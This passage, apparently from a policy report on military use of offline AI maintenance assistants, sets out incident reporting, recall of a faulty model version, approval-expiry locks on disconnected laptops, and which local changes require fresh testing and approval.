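Soldiers should report a dangerous answer even if nobody acted on it. They don't need to know the cause, because NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response covers accidental malfunctions as well as attacks. The report should include the device, the software version, the question, the answer, the cited page and any harm. This is short enough to send even over a standard HF link. During radio silence, the soldier can write the report down and warn nearby crews in person.

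Suppose headquarters learns that version 7 of an assistant gives the wrong fuel pressure, and that 40 laptops have it. The people responsible for the tool then need to:

1. Choose the narrowest remedy that works: hiding a passage, blocking a task, returning to an earlier version or switching off generated answers.
2. Send a signed notice by every available route, including voice and courier.
3. Record which laptops have confirmed the change, which crews know by voice only, and which nobody has reached.
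4. Search the logs for soldiers who received the wrong figure, and inspect the equipment they worked on.

The last step matters because correcting the laptop does not fix an engine that a mechanic has already set to the wrong pressure. Returning to an earlier version also takes preparation. A device with rollback protection rejects old packs, so the publisher has to reissue the old content under a higher version number.

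Some notices can travel without a continuous link. In a store-and-forward network, a device holds a message until it comes within range of another device, perhaps in a passing truck, and passes it on. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), the white paper on tactical networks, notes that NASA uses this principle for deep-space links. The paper also describes the switch back to guaranteed timing after an outage as an unsolved problem, but a recall notice or a log can tolerate some delay.

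A withdrawal order cannot reach a laptop that has no contact with other people or devices. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026) criticizes existing security frameworks for assuming connections that disconnected units lack. If three of the 40 laptops remain out of reach, only a control already installed on them can stop version 7.

### Expiry dates and their cost

An expiry date can end the tool's approval on a device that has lost contact. The device renews the approval at regular intervals while it has a link. If it loses contact, the approval eventually runs out. This date is separate from a knowledge pack's expiry date because it covers the whole tool.

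Suppose a laptop renews its 30-day approval for the tool, loses contact the same day and stays offline for 45 days. If headquarters discovers a fault just after the link drops, the faulty tool locks when the approval expires, 15 days before headquarters could have reached the laptop. But if there is no fault, the crew loses a working tool for those 15 days, perhaps during a battle. An enemy who knew the rule could also jam the link until the tool locked.

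Whether the tool should be locked depends on how likely a serious fault is and how much harm it would do. If the chance of a serious fault is 2 percent, locking the tool makes sense only if a day with the fault does more than 49 times as much harm as a day with a sound tool does good. A maintenance assistant that displays its sources probably doesn't meet that condition, but a tool that suggests drug doses might.

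When the approval expires, the software can switch off generated answers and leave search and the manuals working, so the crew can still look up information, though less conveniently. A commander could also extend the approval for a fixed number of days, with a name and reason recorded in the log. The armed force must control the expiry lock, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor's automatic license lock could violate that requirement.

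### Changes that need fresh approval

An approval covers the version that people tested, so the file should say in advance which local changes end it.

| Change | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Signed correction to a manual already in the library | The publisher's usual checks, but no new approval |
| Manual for a new machine | Tests on that machine, then the commander's permission |
| New standing instructions, match threshold or reasoning setting | New performance tests |
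| A rule that users write into the model's instructions, as in the Brazilian tool | New performance tests |
| New model, adapter or compressed file | All performance tests and a security review |
| Different laptop or operating system | Security review, and tests of speed, heat and battery life |
| Access to a parts database or a radio | Security review, and tests of what the model could do by mistake |
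| New task, such as drafting orders | Tests on that task, then the commander's permission |

A unit in the field can't carry out most of these tests, so the software should block the changes that need them. It can't always block a new use, however. For example, a crew may ask the assistant about a captured enemy generator even though the library has no manual for it. If the commander allows this in an emergency, the crew should know that no test covers the answer, and the log should record who allowed it.
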